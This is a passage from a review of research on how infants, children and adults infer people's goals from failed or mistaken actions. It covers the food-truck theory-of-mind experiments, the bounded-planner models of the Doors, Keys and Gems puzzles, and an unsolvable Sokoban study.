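Infants also react to why an action failed. *Unwilling versus unable* reports experiments in which an adult did not give an infant a toy, either because she was unwilling and teased the infant or played with the toy herself, or because she was unable to, for example because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient with the unwilling adult, reaching for the toy or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no difference. The infant ended up without the toy in both cases, so the older infants must have been responding to something in the adult's behaviour besides the result.

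The ages at which infants succeed are less consistent when they have to reason about how one character sees another. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions when Inferring Others' Social Preferences*, showed 12-month-olds a cartoon circle trying to climb a hill. One shape (the helper) pushed it up and another (the hinderer) pushed it down. If the helper succeeded, infants later looked longer when the circle approached the hinderer (26.7 seconds) than when it approached the helper (11.0 seconds). If the helper tried and failed, the difference was not significant. Sixteen-month-olds expected the circle to approach the helper even when the helper had failed.

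The negative result at 12 months is weak evidence. Each group had only eight infants, and Lee and colleagues calculate that the test had a 9% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. In another of their experiments, 12-month-olds did take the helper's intention into account when the video left the outcome unclear. Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hamlin in which infants made their own choice. In that experiment, 8-month-olds, but not 5-month-olds, preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer. Mascaro and Kovács note that researchers still dispute how reliably infants prefer helpers, even when the help succeeds.

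### Why these goals were not impossible

Almost all the goals in these experiments were achievable. The dumbbell came apart when the children pulled it, and the white-gloved hand could have taken the fourth block if the other hand had let go. Robson and Kuhlmeier mention evidence that infants attribute goals even to movements that no human body could make, but the goals in those cases were still achievable.

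Studies with objects out of reach come closer to the case of a goal that cannot be achieved. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* cites a finding by Warneken and Tomasello that 14-month-olds help other people get an object they cannot reach. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, an experimenter rolled a toy car out of her own reach in front of 16-month-olds, then fetched it with a rake. For some infants, she first stretched towards the car and said that she couldn't get it. These infants were more likely to learn to use the rake, according to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial that summarises the study. The experimenter could not get the car with her arm alone, but she could with the rake, just as the adults in Warneken and Tomasello's study could get the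 object with an infant's help. Infants seem to treat a failed reach as a reason to look for another way to get the object, which makes sense only if they think it may still be possible to get it.

The experiments show that infants and toddlers can attribute a goal without seeing it achieved. In Bayesian terms, a failed attempt can be evidence for the goal it failed to reach. The experiments do not show how infants weigh an impossible goal against a possible one, because none presented infants with both. They also did not measure which goal infants thought likely before the attempt began, so they cannot show whether infants give impossible goals a lower prior probability. A direct test would need an adult to tug at a dumbbell that the child knows is a single solid piece, while another that can be pulled apart lies within the adult's reach.

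## The food truck that is not there

When an infant watches someone strain towards a toy, both of them can see the toy. Someone who goes looking for a thing that is elsewhere is harder to interpret, because the observer has to work out what the person believes as well as what they want. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed, and needed the book so badly that he crossed the campus in case it was open. The second explanation is more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is already carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and just wanted to use the drop box.

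A strong desire and a weak belief can produce the same walk as a weaker desire and a stronger belief, so Harold's behaviour alone does not show how strong either one is. The example of the student who looks for a Mexican food truck comes from Baker and colleagues' experiment on how people handle this problem, reported in full in 2017.

### The experiment

Participants watched short animations of a student leaving an office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and on some days only one truck comes. From the office, the student can see the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The display marked which parts of the campus the student could see. Participants could see both spots, so in the main scenario they knew from the start that the Mexican truck had not come.

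After each animation, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly the student had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The researchers varied the number of trucks, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path to make 78 scenarios. They left five out of the main analysis because in those the student took the long way round to the far spot, which makes no sense whatever the student believes or wants. Seventeen people from a university participant pool took part, and the researchers excluded one who had not understood the instructions. They changed the truck labels and the student's name and colour between animations so that participants would not apply what they had learned about one student to the next.

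When the student walked past the Korean truck, saw the Lebanese truck behind the building and turned back, participants judged that the student liked Mexican food most, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also judged that the student had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Baker and colleagues model the observer as working backwards from an actor who sees, believes and then acts. For a single action, with their symbols slightly changed, Bayes' rule becomes:

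P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the situation, v is what the student sees, b₀ and b₁ are the student's beliefs before and after seeing it, d is how much the student likes each truck, and a is the action. The last factor is the prior. The other three give the probability that the student would see v from that position, would revise b₀ to b₁ on seeing it, and would then take action a. As in the earlier maze model, the student usually picks the better action but sometimes a worse one.

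The true location of the trucks affects the student's action only through what the student sees, so the formula works the same way whether the student's belief about the far spot is true or false.

The more the student wants the Mexican truck, the less likely it has to be there for looking to be worthwhile. In the 2011 version of the model, the student loses 1 point per step, and each truck is worth between −20 and 100 points. Suppose the Korean truck is 3 steps away and worth 40. The student must walk 8 steps to see the far spot, and from there it is 2 steps to the far truck or 5 back to the Korean one. Going straight to the Korean truck earns 40 − 3 = 37 points. If the Mexican truck is worth 60, looking first earns 50 points when it is there and 27 when it is not (assuming the student likes Lebanese food too little to settle for it). Looking is then worthwhile if the student thinks the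 chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 43%. If the Mexican truck is worth 100, a chance of 16% is enough. An observer who sees the student go round the building can't tell whether the student values the Mexican truck at 60 and thinks it fairly likely to be there, or values it at 100 and thinks it unlikely, just as an observer at the library can't tell whether Harold is hopeful or desperate.

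### Following the three frames

The full model considers many strengths of belief and desire, but a simpler version shows why the Mexican truck is the student's most likely favourite. Suppose the student is certain of one of three things: the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, it holds the Mexican truck, or it is empty. Suppose also that the student never makes a mistake and will always walk further for food they like better. Six possible orders of preference and three possible beliefs make 18 combinations, which the observer initially treats as equally likely.

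| Frame | What the observer has seen | Combinations left | Korean is favourite | Lebanese is favourite | Mexican is favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student leaves the office, with the Korean truck in view | 18 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | The student has passed the Korean truck and can see the Lebanese one | 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | The student has gone back to the Korean truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

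Between frames 1 and 2, P(a | b, d) is 1 if the student prefers the truck they expect in the far spot to the Korean truck, and 0 otherwise. Three preference orders meet this condition if the student expects the Lebanese truck, and three do if the student expects the Mexican one. A student who expects the far spot to be empty has no reason to go there.

At frame 2 the student sees the Lebanese truck, so b₁ is now correct whatever b₀ was. The student turns back with probability 1 only if they prefer Korean food to Lebanese. This rules out a student who expected the Lebanese truck, because they would have made the trip only if they preferred Lebanese to Korean. A student who expected the Mexican truck would turn back only if they ranked Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third, which is the order participants gave.

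In the full model, no probability falls to exactly zero, because the student can make mistakes and have uncertain beliefs. Baker and colleagues report that if the student pauses briefly at the corner on seeing the Lebanese truck, the pause counts as weak evidence, in both the model and the participants' judgments, that the student was hoping for something else.

If the far spot is empty, all six remaining students go back to the Korean truck, so turning back does not distinguish between them. Lebanese and Mexican stay tied as the favourite. Participants likewise rated these two trucks about equally when neither was there.

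### A student who always knows the truth

The researchers compared the model with a variant called TrueBelief, in which the student knows where every truck is. In the simplified version, the only unknown is then which of the six orders of preference the student has. Passing the Korean truck requires preferring Lebanese food to Korean, and turning back requires the opposite, so no order fits. If the student can make mistakes, the model can explain the walk only by treating part of it as a mistake.

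TrueBelief also cannot infer how much the student likes Mexican food. A student who knows that the Mexican truck is absent will act the same way whether they love its food or hate it. P(a | d) is therefore the same whatever value the student places on the Mexican truck, and the posterior for that value stays equal to the prior no matter what the student does. The walled-in square had the same problem under the convention that fixed its likelihood at 0.5.

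In 2011, Baker and colleagues also tested a model in which the student could start with a false belief but never corrected it. This model has difficulty explaining why the student turned back, because a student who still expected the Mexican truck would have kept going. Explaining people's answer requires a model in which the student starts with a false belief and then corrects that belief.

### How well the models fit

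The 2017 paper measures how closely each model's predictions correlate with the average ratings. To avoid rewarding models for having more adjustable parameters, the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to some scenarios and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows the truth (TrueBelief) | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
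| A rule based only on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief does fairly well on desires because people usually walk towards what they want. It fails completely on beliefs because participants often attributed beliefs that did not match the trucks' real positions.

The 0.91 correlation for desires mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and turning back. Participants' desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07). The model therefore gets seven broad patterns right, including the one with the missing truck, but there is little evidence that it captures finer differences in how much people think the student likes each truck.

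The movement rule matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. It uses ten fitted weights to turn the direction of movement directly into ratings, without representing a mind. However, its predictions fell into two clusters, and it predicted the desire ratings worst of the four models. The argument for joint inference depends on the full model predicting both beliefs and desires well.

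The 2011 paper gives similar figures for the full model, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The two papers appear to analyse the same ratings, since the numbers of participants, exclusions and scenarios all match, so this is not an independent replication.

### When the favourite is closed

A second experiment in the 2017 paper had 176 participants and included carts that were present but closed. Participants knew the actor preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. They could not see the carts and had to infer their positions from the actor's path. In one scenario, the actor saw the north spot and then went to the west spot to eat. Participants thought the Afghani cart was probably in the west, but also thought it possible that it was in the north and closed, and that the actor had settled for Burmese food. The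 full model correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, isolate the effect of a restaurant being closed by keeping the diner's path the same. The diner starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, and goes back to the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best. If it is open, the same walk doesn't fit any strong preference, because the diner went out of their way toward it and then did not eat there.

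If a restaurant is open, a person who does not want its food is much more likely to turn away than a person who does. If it is closed, both are about equally likely to turn away, so the turn does not weaken the earlier evidence from the walk. An observer who ignored the closed sign would wrongly count the turn as evidence that the restaurant was not the diner's favourite.

### Wanting the truck and heading for it

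Participants know that the Mexican truck is unavailable throughout, yet they conclude that the student wants it most. To reach this conclusion, they only need to allow that the student may be mistaken about which trucks are there. A program that excludes unavailable goals at the start would miss the right answer.

However, participants rated how much the student liked each truck, which is not the same as the student's goal at a given moment. A person can still like Mexican food on a day when the truck has not come. By frame 3 the student's goal is clearly to eat at the Korean truck, although the Mexican truck is still their favourite. Baker and colleagues said in 2011 that they had not tried to separate general desires from current goals.

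One could also say that the student never had an impossible goal, because the immediate goal was to find out what was behind the building, and the student achieved it. Baker and colleagues accept that people might explain the walk either way. Their model has no separate goal of finding out, but the student in the model can still go to look. If the wall had a window near the student's starting point, for example, the student would sometimes go to the window first, because knowing which truck is behind the building helps with getting lunch.

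The ratings are weak evidence about whether people discount an unobtainable goal in advance, because participants gave them only after the student had moved. The most relevant scenarios are those in which the student goes straight to the Korean truck without checking the far spot. Participants' ratings were the same whether the Lebanese truck was behind the building or had not come at all, so a truck's absence did not by itself make them think the student liked it less. That is reasonable for a question about liking, but they might have answered differently if asked where the student was going.

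The student also gives up on the Mexican truck as soon as they learn it isn't there, but the person who stands for a long time at the locked conference room may already know the door is locked. In the food-truck model, the student gains nothing by waiting near an empty parking spot, so the model does not explain why a long pause should be evidence for a goal the actor knows they can't achieve.

### Children and the missing fruit

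Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, adapted the task into a cartoon for children. A hungry bunny points at a tree with three fruits, says "I want that one!" and knocks them all down. One fruit lands in plain sight, one rolls behind a wall, and one rolls off the platform and is lost. In the version that matches the food-truck case, the bunny passes the visible fruit, looks behind the wall, and returns to take the visible one. The best explanation is that the bunny wanted the fruit that rolled off the platform.

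The final sample had 103 children aged three to six and 54 adults, each of whom saw one of three versions. In one, the bunny took the visible fruit straight away, and in another it went behind the wall and took the fruit there. The bunny got what it wanted in both, and all age groups usually identified its favourite. In the third version, where the bunny came back from behind the wall, most three- and four-year-olds thought its favourite was the fruit it ended up with. Five- and six-year-olds were somewhat more likely to choose the missing fruit, and adults were more likely still.

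Richardson and colleagues compared the answers with three models across all the versions. In the first, the bunny's favourite is whatever it takes. The second includes the effort of taking the path but not the bunny's beliefs, and the third is the full model.

| Age group | Outcome only | Desires without beliefs | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 5–6 years | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
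| Adults | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The full model has only a small lead among adults because two of the three versions barely distinguish it from the model without beliefs. The change with age is clearer. The researchers excluded anyone who could not say which fruit had rolled away, so forgetting the missing fruit does not explain the younger children's answers.

Four-year-olds find this hard, although toddlers can complete an adult's failed attempt to pull a dumbbell apart. The difference may be that the toddler sees the adult pull at the dumbbell itself, whereas the bunny knocks down all three fruits together, and the one it wants has gone by the time it sets off. The child has to infer what the bunny hoped to find from what it turned down. Richardson and colleagues suggest that younger children may instead be less inclined to think a detour needs explaining, or may find it hard to look past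 the fruit that the bunny finally takes.

### Which beliefs people mention

The student has many beliefs that are irrelevant to the walk, such as that the Korean truck is in the near spot. People explaining why the student went round the building would be more likely to mention the false belief that the Mexican truck was on the other side. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people mention one belief rather than another. Forty-one participants watched scenarios in which a player searched boxes for keys to reach a treasure chest. In many of the 18 scenarios, the player had a false belief and changed plans after opening an empty box. Participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one.

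The researchers scored each statement in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that the player held the belief. Informativity was how much a listener would learn from the statement if they could see the scene but had not drawn conclusions from the player's actions. Causal relevance depended on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether having it would have led to the observed actions.

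Causal relevance correlated with people's rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and adding both to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. For example, if a player walks to box 1, "the player believes that box 2 is empty" may be almost certainly true but is a poor explanation. "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" is a better one, even if the box turns out to be empty.

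Accuracy was low partly because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible. Participants knew that the player wanted the chest, and the model assumed that the chest was reachable, so the study does not show how people decide whether a false belief or a different goal explains someone's actions.

In one scenario, the model's scores differed from participants' judgments because it overestimated how well the player would plan. The player walked to a distant box. One statement was that the player thought a red key was in either that box or a nearer one. The model gave this statement a low score because a rational player who believed it would have checked the nearer box first. Participants ranked it higher. They may have read the "or" differently, but Ying and colleagues also suggest that the model needs to allow for players who choose poor routes to their goals.

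## The gem the actor has locked out of reach

The student who went looking for the Mexican food truck had a false belief about where it was, but planned sensibly given that belief. People can also have all the facts and still fail because they don't think far enough ahead, as when someone locks themselves out of the house despite knowing where the keys are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) and Alanqary and colleagues (2021) used a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems to study how observers interpret this kind of failure. An animated figure moves through a maze and tries to get one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so a figure that uses a key in the wrong place may not be able to get another.

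Suppose the red gem is behind two locked doors. The figure has one key, and two more are in a locked cupboard. It should open the cupboard first, because it will then have a key for each door. If it uses its key on the first door instead, it will have no key for the second and no way to get one, so it can no longer reach the gem.

### What people say when the door opens

Alanqary and colleagues made 16 animations of four kinds. In some, the figure took an efficient route. In others, it took a few wrong steps and corrected them, went back for a key it had neglected, or used up every key it could get and could never reach the gem. Each animation paused at several points, and participants selected the gem they thought the figure most likely wanted, or more than one if the gems seemed equally likely.

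The researchers recruited 20 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded two for failing comprehension questions or for guessing so indiscriminately that they scored very few points. Participants earned points in proportion to the probability they assigned to the true goal, and received a dollar for every ten points. The average score was 28.

In the example, the figure wants the red gem and uses its key to open the first door at step 8, without collecting the other two keys. Participants identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened. The Boltzmann model instead lowered its probability for the red gem at step 8 and raised its probability for the yellow gem, because the yellow gem was now the only one the figure could reach without a key.

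Alanqary and colleagues describe participants as recognising the goal despite knowing that the figure could not reach it. Participants could see the whole maze, so they could have worked out that the gem was out of reach, but they reported only which gem the figure wanted. At step 8, some may have overlooked the missing keys, as the figure did. Such an oversight is much less plausible once the figure is standing at the second door with no key.

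The payment rule also affects how to read the averages. Someone who thinks red is 60% likely and yellow 40% likely can expect 0.6 of the available points by selecting only red, and 0.5 by selecting both, so they do better to select only their favourite. A high average for the red gem therefore shows that most people favoured it, but not how sure each of them was.

### A planner that stops short

Explaining these judgements requires an observer whose model of the actor allows for the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such a model from A*, a standard search method, and Alanqary and colleagues extended it. The modelled actor alternates between planning and moving, in four stages.

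First, the actor draws a random search budget, the number of possible states it will examine before it stops thinking. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, r and q. This works like a series of weighted coin tosses in which each toss has probability q of adding one state to the budget, and the tosses end after r of them have failed to add one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r to 2 and q to 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. About 12% of budgets are ten states or fewer, and about 3% are over 100.

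The actor then searches from its current position, favouring states that look promising. It scores each state s by adding the cost of getting there, c(s), to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, h(s, g), and picks the next state to examine with probability:

P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

Ordinary A* always takes the state with the lowest total. Here γ adds some randomness, and a larger γ means a more erratic search.

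When the budget runs out, the actor adopts as its plan the moves that lead to the last state it examined. The plan is usually partial, since the search may have stopped well short of the gem. The actor then carries out the plan, and draws a new budget and searches again only when it reaches the end of the plan or a state outside it.

The short-sightedness comes largely from h, the estimate of remaining distance. Alanqary and colleagues measured this distance through the maze as if there were no doors, so a locked door does not make a gem look further away. Suppose the red gem is six squares to the right of the figure, with the first door immediately in front of the figure and the second door four squares away. The cupboard door is two squares to the figure's left, and the two keys are one square beyond that door. Each step, key pickup and key use adds 1 to the length of a plan.

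| State the actor might consider | Cost so far | Estimated distance left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the cupboard | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| First door open | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Standing at the second door, without a key | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Holding both keys from the cupboard | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| At the red gem, by the correct route | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The search goes through the first door because that has the lower total, and continues along the corridor, where the total stays at 7. If the budget runs out there, the actor sets off to open the door. The search would have to continue through states that look much worse, including one further from the gem than the start, to find the correct route. In a real maze, where the figure can move in many directions, a search of 38 states could easily end before finding it.

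Randomness in the search contributes little to this mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which makes the search about 22,000 times as likely to pick a state with a total of 7 as one with a total of 8. The actor goes to the wrong door because it reliably follows its estimate of the distance.

### Why the lost gem remains a candidate

An observer who uses this planner considers how often someone who wanted the red gem would stop thinking so early that they would open the door, rather than whether opening it is a good way to get that gem.

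Suppose 30% of searches for the red gem end with a plan to open the first door. An actor who wanted the yellow gem, which is in another part of the maze, would open that door only by accident, say 1% of the time. If the two gems were equally likely beforehand, opening the door raises the probability that the actor wants the red gem to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01), or about 97%, even though opening it makes the red gem unreachable.

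A planner with full foresight never opens the door when it wants the red gem, which is why the cost formula ruled red out. If the planner plans perfectly but sometimes presses the wrong button, opening the door is a slip whichever gem it wants. If the chance of that slip is 1% for either gem, the probability that it wants the red gem stays at 50%. The observer then learns nothing about the goal from the door opening, even though it is the most informative move in the animation.

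The steps down the corridor are further evidence that the figure wants the red gem. Under the bounded planner, a figure that wants the red gem has already planned those steps and will almost certainly take them, whereas one that wants the yellow gem and has opened the door by accident should turn round.

At the second door, the actor's plan ends and it searches again. No route to the red gem exists, but a limited search may end without establishing that. The states nearest the gem are still the ones in front of the second door, so the actor's new plans tend to keep it there. The unreachable gem therefore still makes some actions more likely than others, a difference that the fixed likelihood for the walled-in square could not represent.

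However, the planner has no rule for giving up. A person who reaches the second door and understands the problem might walk away or decide to take the yellow gem instead. The bounded planner makes walking away somewhat unlikely for anyone who still wants the red gem, and in this puzzle the model keeps the figure's goal fixed.

### What each component contributes

The full model for this puzzle allows for two kinds of mistake. The figure may make a short-sighted plan because its search is limited, or it may occasionally take a random action instead of the planned one. Across all 16 animations, the model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.87 (± 0.04), the highest of the models that Alanqary and colleagues compared.

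Without the limited search, the modeled actor plans fully and sometimes slips. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Alanqary and colleagues found that this reduced model and the Boltzmann model both did much worse than the full model on animations with mistaken plans, but slightly better on animations where the figure only took a few wrong steps. With the slips removed instead, the model could still account for a badly planned route, but it did much worse when the figure stepped the wrong way and immediately corrected itself. The two components are not interchangeable, because randomness in single actions does not explain well a long sequence of moves that all follow from one bad plan.

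A second experiment in the same study also supports this. Twenty-seven people watched an actor stack lettered blocks and judged which of five words it was spelling. The Boltzmann model did well even when the actor planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the actor needed to undo only one or two actions, which the model could explain as slips. A ruined plan is harder to explain as slips when the actor in the gem task has walked all the way to a locked door.

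The block experiment also included an actor who had the goal slightly wrong and spelled "cwoer" instead of "cower". Participants identified the intended word once all its letters were stacked, even though they were in the wrong order. The full model did the same, because it included the possibility that the actor would confuse a word with a rearrangement of its letters. The Boltzmann model rated "cower" and "power" equally until the actor had corrected the spelling.

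In both versions of the gem study, the researchers fitted the models' parameters to the same judgements they used to score the models. The workshop version went further, fitting each model separately to every animation, and reached a correlation of 0.88. Alanqary and colleagues justified this by arguing that observers adjust their expectations to each individual. That may be true, but a model with more adjustable parameters can more easily fit chance variation in 18 people's answers. The food-truck researchers, by contrast, tested their models on scenarios they had not used for fitting. The gem study's fitting is less of a concern for the illustrative case, where the Boltzmann model's inferences move in the wrong direction.

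### Following an actor with a set of guesses

The bounded planner makes the exact probability of a goal hard to calculate, because the observer does not see the planner's budgets or plans. A program would have to add up the probabilities of every series of partial plans that could have produced the behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead used a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a collection of guesses and revises them as evidence arrives. They called their version Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

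Each guess, or particle, combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each move, the program gives more weight to the particles whose predictions match the figure's new position. It plans again for a particle only when that particle's plan has run out or no longer applies. This saves a lot of computation because the program never has to solve the whole maze for every gem.

A wrong prediction does not eliminate a particle, because the program allows for small errors in its observations. With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a particle that places the figure one square from its actual position loses a factor of about 3,000 in weight relative to one that places it correctly. Despite this large penalty, the particle can regain relative weight if the other particles' predictions are even worse.

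Particles with very low weights can still disappear when the program replaces poor guesses with copies of better ones. The algorithm therefore includes a step called rejuvenation, which sometimes proposes a new goal, favouring goals close to the figure's current position. It can also keep the goal and revise the plan from around the point where the predicted path departed from the real one. Rejuvenation can bring back a goal that the program dropped early on, unlike recognition programs that filter goals out permanently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that rejuvenation was necessary for following failed plans.

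A small pilot compared the program with people. It had eight participants according to the main text, but five according to the supplement. Participants watched ten animations, six of which showed poor or failed plans, and used sliders every six steps to rate how likely the figure was to want each gem. The program's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model.

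The Boltzmann model had an unusual advantage in this comparison. Calculating the value of each of the puzzle's roughly 100,000 states was too slow, so the researchers gave the model all the animations in advance and had it concentrate on the states that appeared in them. A version without this help could not distinguish between the gems at all.

One animation shows why the Boltzmann model still did badly. The figure picks up a key, opens a door near the yellow gem, and then goes back for a second key it needs for the blue gem. People and the particle filter switch to blue when the figure turns back, and their ratings correlate at 0.99. The Boltzmann model continues to favour yellow, because in that model an actor can easily undo its earlier moves by chance.

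### Two ways of failing at a dead end

The rival methods fail in different ways when the figure can no longer reach the gem it wants. In the animation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues examine most closely, the figure wants the blue gem. It ignores two keys at the bottom of the maze at step 19, then uses its only key on the first door at step 21, which leaves it unable to reach any of the gems. The particle filter identifies blue as the goal at step 19 and still does when the door opens.

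The Boltzmann model infers that the figure wants the red gem, and this inference doesn't change. It starts to favour red early because a gem loses a tenth of its value for each step the figure must take to reach it, so actions matter less when the gem is far away. Suppose a figure can step towards a gem or away from it. With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, the model gives the step towards the gem a probability of 0.65 if the gem is five steps away, but only 0.53 if it is 20 steps away. If both gems lie in the same direction, every step towards them therefore favours the nearer one, even though the step is equally sensible for both.

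Once the key is gone, the figure's later actions cannot correct the model's inference. In this version, an unreachable gem has a value of zero whatever the figure does next, so all the available actions are equally good whether the figure wants the blue gem or the red one. Each action therefore has the same probability under every goal, and the posterior stops changing with red still ahead. The Boltzmann model that Alanqary and colleagues used a year later penalizes each move instead of discounting distant rewards. When a gem is lost, that model's inference shifts towards one the figure can still reach, as it did in their illustrative case.

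The other rival is a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method that compares the shortest route to each gem with the shortest route that starts with what the figure has already done. When the figure in the main example can no longer reach any of the three gems, the program has nothing to compare and gives each a probability of one third, including the red gem, which it had previously ruled out.

In a second animation of a failed attempt, the yellow gem is still within reach after the figure makes its mistake. The program then infers that the figure wanted the yellow gem all along. The particle filter identifies the blue gem as the goal slightly before the mistake.

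Despite these failures, the planning-based method was the most accurate of the three when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested them on a larger set of imperfect routes through the gem maze. Three quarters of the way along a route, it ranked the right goal first 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the Boltzmann model with advance access and 70% for the particle filter. The particle filter's result is surprising because the researchers had generated the routes with the bounded planner, so the filter had the correct model of the actor. It probably scored lower because of the approximation, as it used only ten particles per gem and no rejuvenation in this test. It was, however, three to four times as fast as the planning-based method.

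The case for the bounded planner as a model of human judgement therefore depends on how its answers change over time, especially when a plan fails. Counting how often a program identifies the right goal on ordinary routes does not test this.

### Whether people need a planner at all

Neither gem study compared its model with a simple rule, such as one that ignores doors and picks the gem the figure has been getting closer to. Such a rule might also pick the red gem when the first door opens. The omission is serious because the bounded planner uses almost the same measure of distance to identify what looks promising. In Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment, a crude rule based on the latest move did nearly as well as inverse planning.

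A later study with lettered blocks gives better evidence that people consider plans. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess what word an actor was spelling, without giving them a list of words. If the actor has stacked blocks that read "ink" and there is a spare "p", "pink" comes to mind. If the actor then puts a "t" on the "p", "pink" still completes the tower but no longer makes sense as the goal. In such scenarios, people were considerably more accurate than a program that only looked for ways to complete partial words. They evidently checked whether the latest move fit the words they had thought of.

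Putting the "t" on the "p" counts against "pink" although it only delays that word, while opening the first door counts in favour of the red gem although it makes that gem impossible to reach. Short-sighted planning can explain both. An actor looking only a move or two ahead can see that it should leave the "p" free, but the trouble with the door doesn't appear until several moves later. An observer who judged each move only by how much it harmed the goal would wrongly treat opening the door as stronger evidence against the red gem than the "t" is against "pink".

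In the 2024 model, the actor's search is no longer random. The actor uses it to estimate the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action, then chooses among the actions with the same Boltzmann formula as before. The formula can therefore still be used when a goal has become unreachable, because a cost estimated from a short search can stay finite if the actor has not yet discovered that the route is blocked. Participants in that study never saw a goal become unreachable, since an actor can always unstack the blocks and start again.

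### Real actors and planned mistakes

The researchers designed the routes in the failed animations to look like short-sighted planning. The 2021 experiment was small, and only one of its four kinds of animation showed a gem lost for good, so it provides little evidence about lost goals. That evidence shows that people can recognise this sort of mistake when the rest of the route makes it fairly clear, but not how often real actors behave like the bounded planner.

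Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the particle filter on five people solving gem puzzles. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the correct gem first in 79% of cases. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) jointly infer each actor's goal and how much computation the actor uses. They tested this on navigation routes, on what people meant by their words, and on human chess moves. Their model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models in all three tasks, and the inferred budgets were related to measures such as players' skill.

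Their approach also suggests that the gem models leave out what an observer learns about how careful the actor is. The bounded planner draws each budget from the same distribution, regardless of how the figure has behaved so far. A human observer who has just seen somebody waste a key may expect them to be careless with the next one, and so may be quicker to interpret another odd move as a mistake.

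Programs based on the bounded planner have since become much faster. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan reports that Sequential Inverse Plan Search can now run faster than real time and handle hundreds of possible goals, while remaining robust to short-sighted mistakes. Speed was one of the practical arguments for filtering out impossible goals, and that argument is weaker if a program can keep them and still run fast enough.

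In both gem studies, the figure could still have reached the gem it wanted at the time it set out. An observer could explain the first part of its route as a sensible attempt, and so needed to assume only one mistake. Zhang and colleagues later gave people goals that were unsolvable from the start. The bounded planner treats the two situations in much the same way, because a figure with one key would set off just as readily towards a gem behind two doors if the maze had never contained another key. Whether people also treat them alike depends partly on how soon they notice that a puzzle has no solution.

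## What people do when set a puzzle with no solution

In the 2024 Sokoban study, Zhang and colleagues gave people puzzles with no solution to find out how they act when a goal cannot be achieved from the start. The same people then watched an actor on the same maps and judged its goal.

### The experiment

In each puzzle, a worker has to push a box onto a marked square. The researchers recruited 100 people (63 women and 37 men, with a median age of 28) through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person tried 23 puzzles, nine of them unsolvable, and could press a button at any point to declare a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers counted a response as abnormal if its total time and number of steps were more than three standard deviations from the average for that puzzle. They excluded five people who had more than three abnormal responses, leaving 95.

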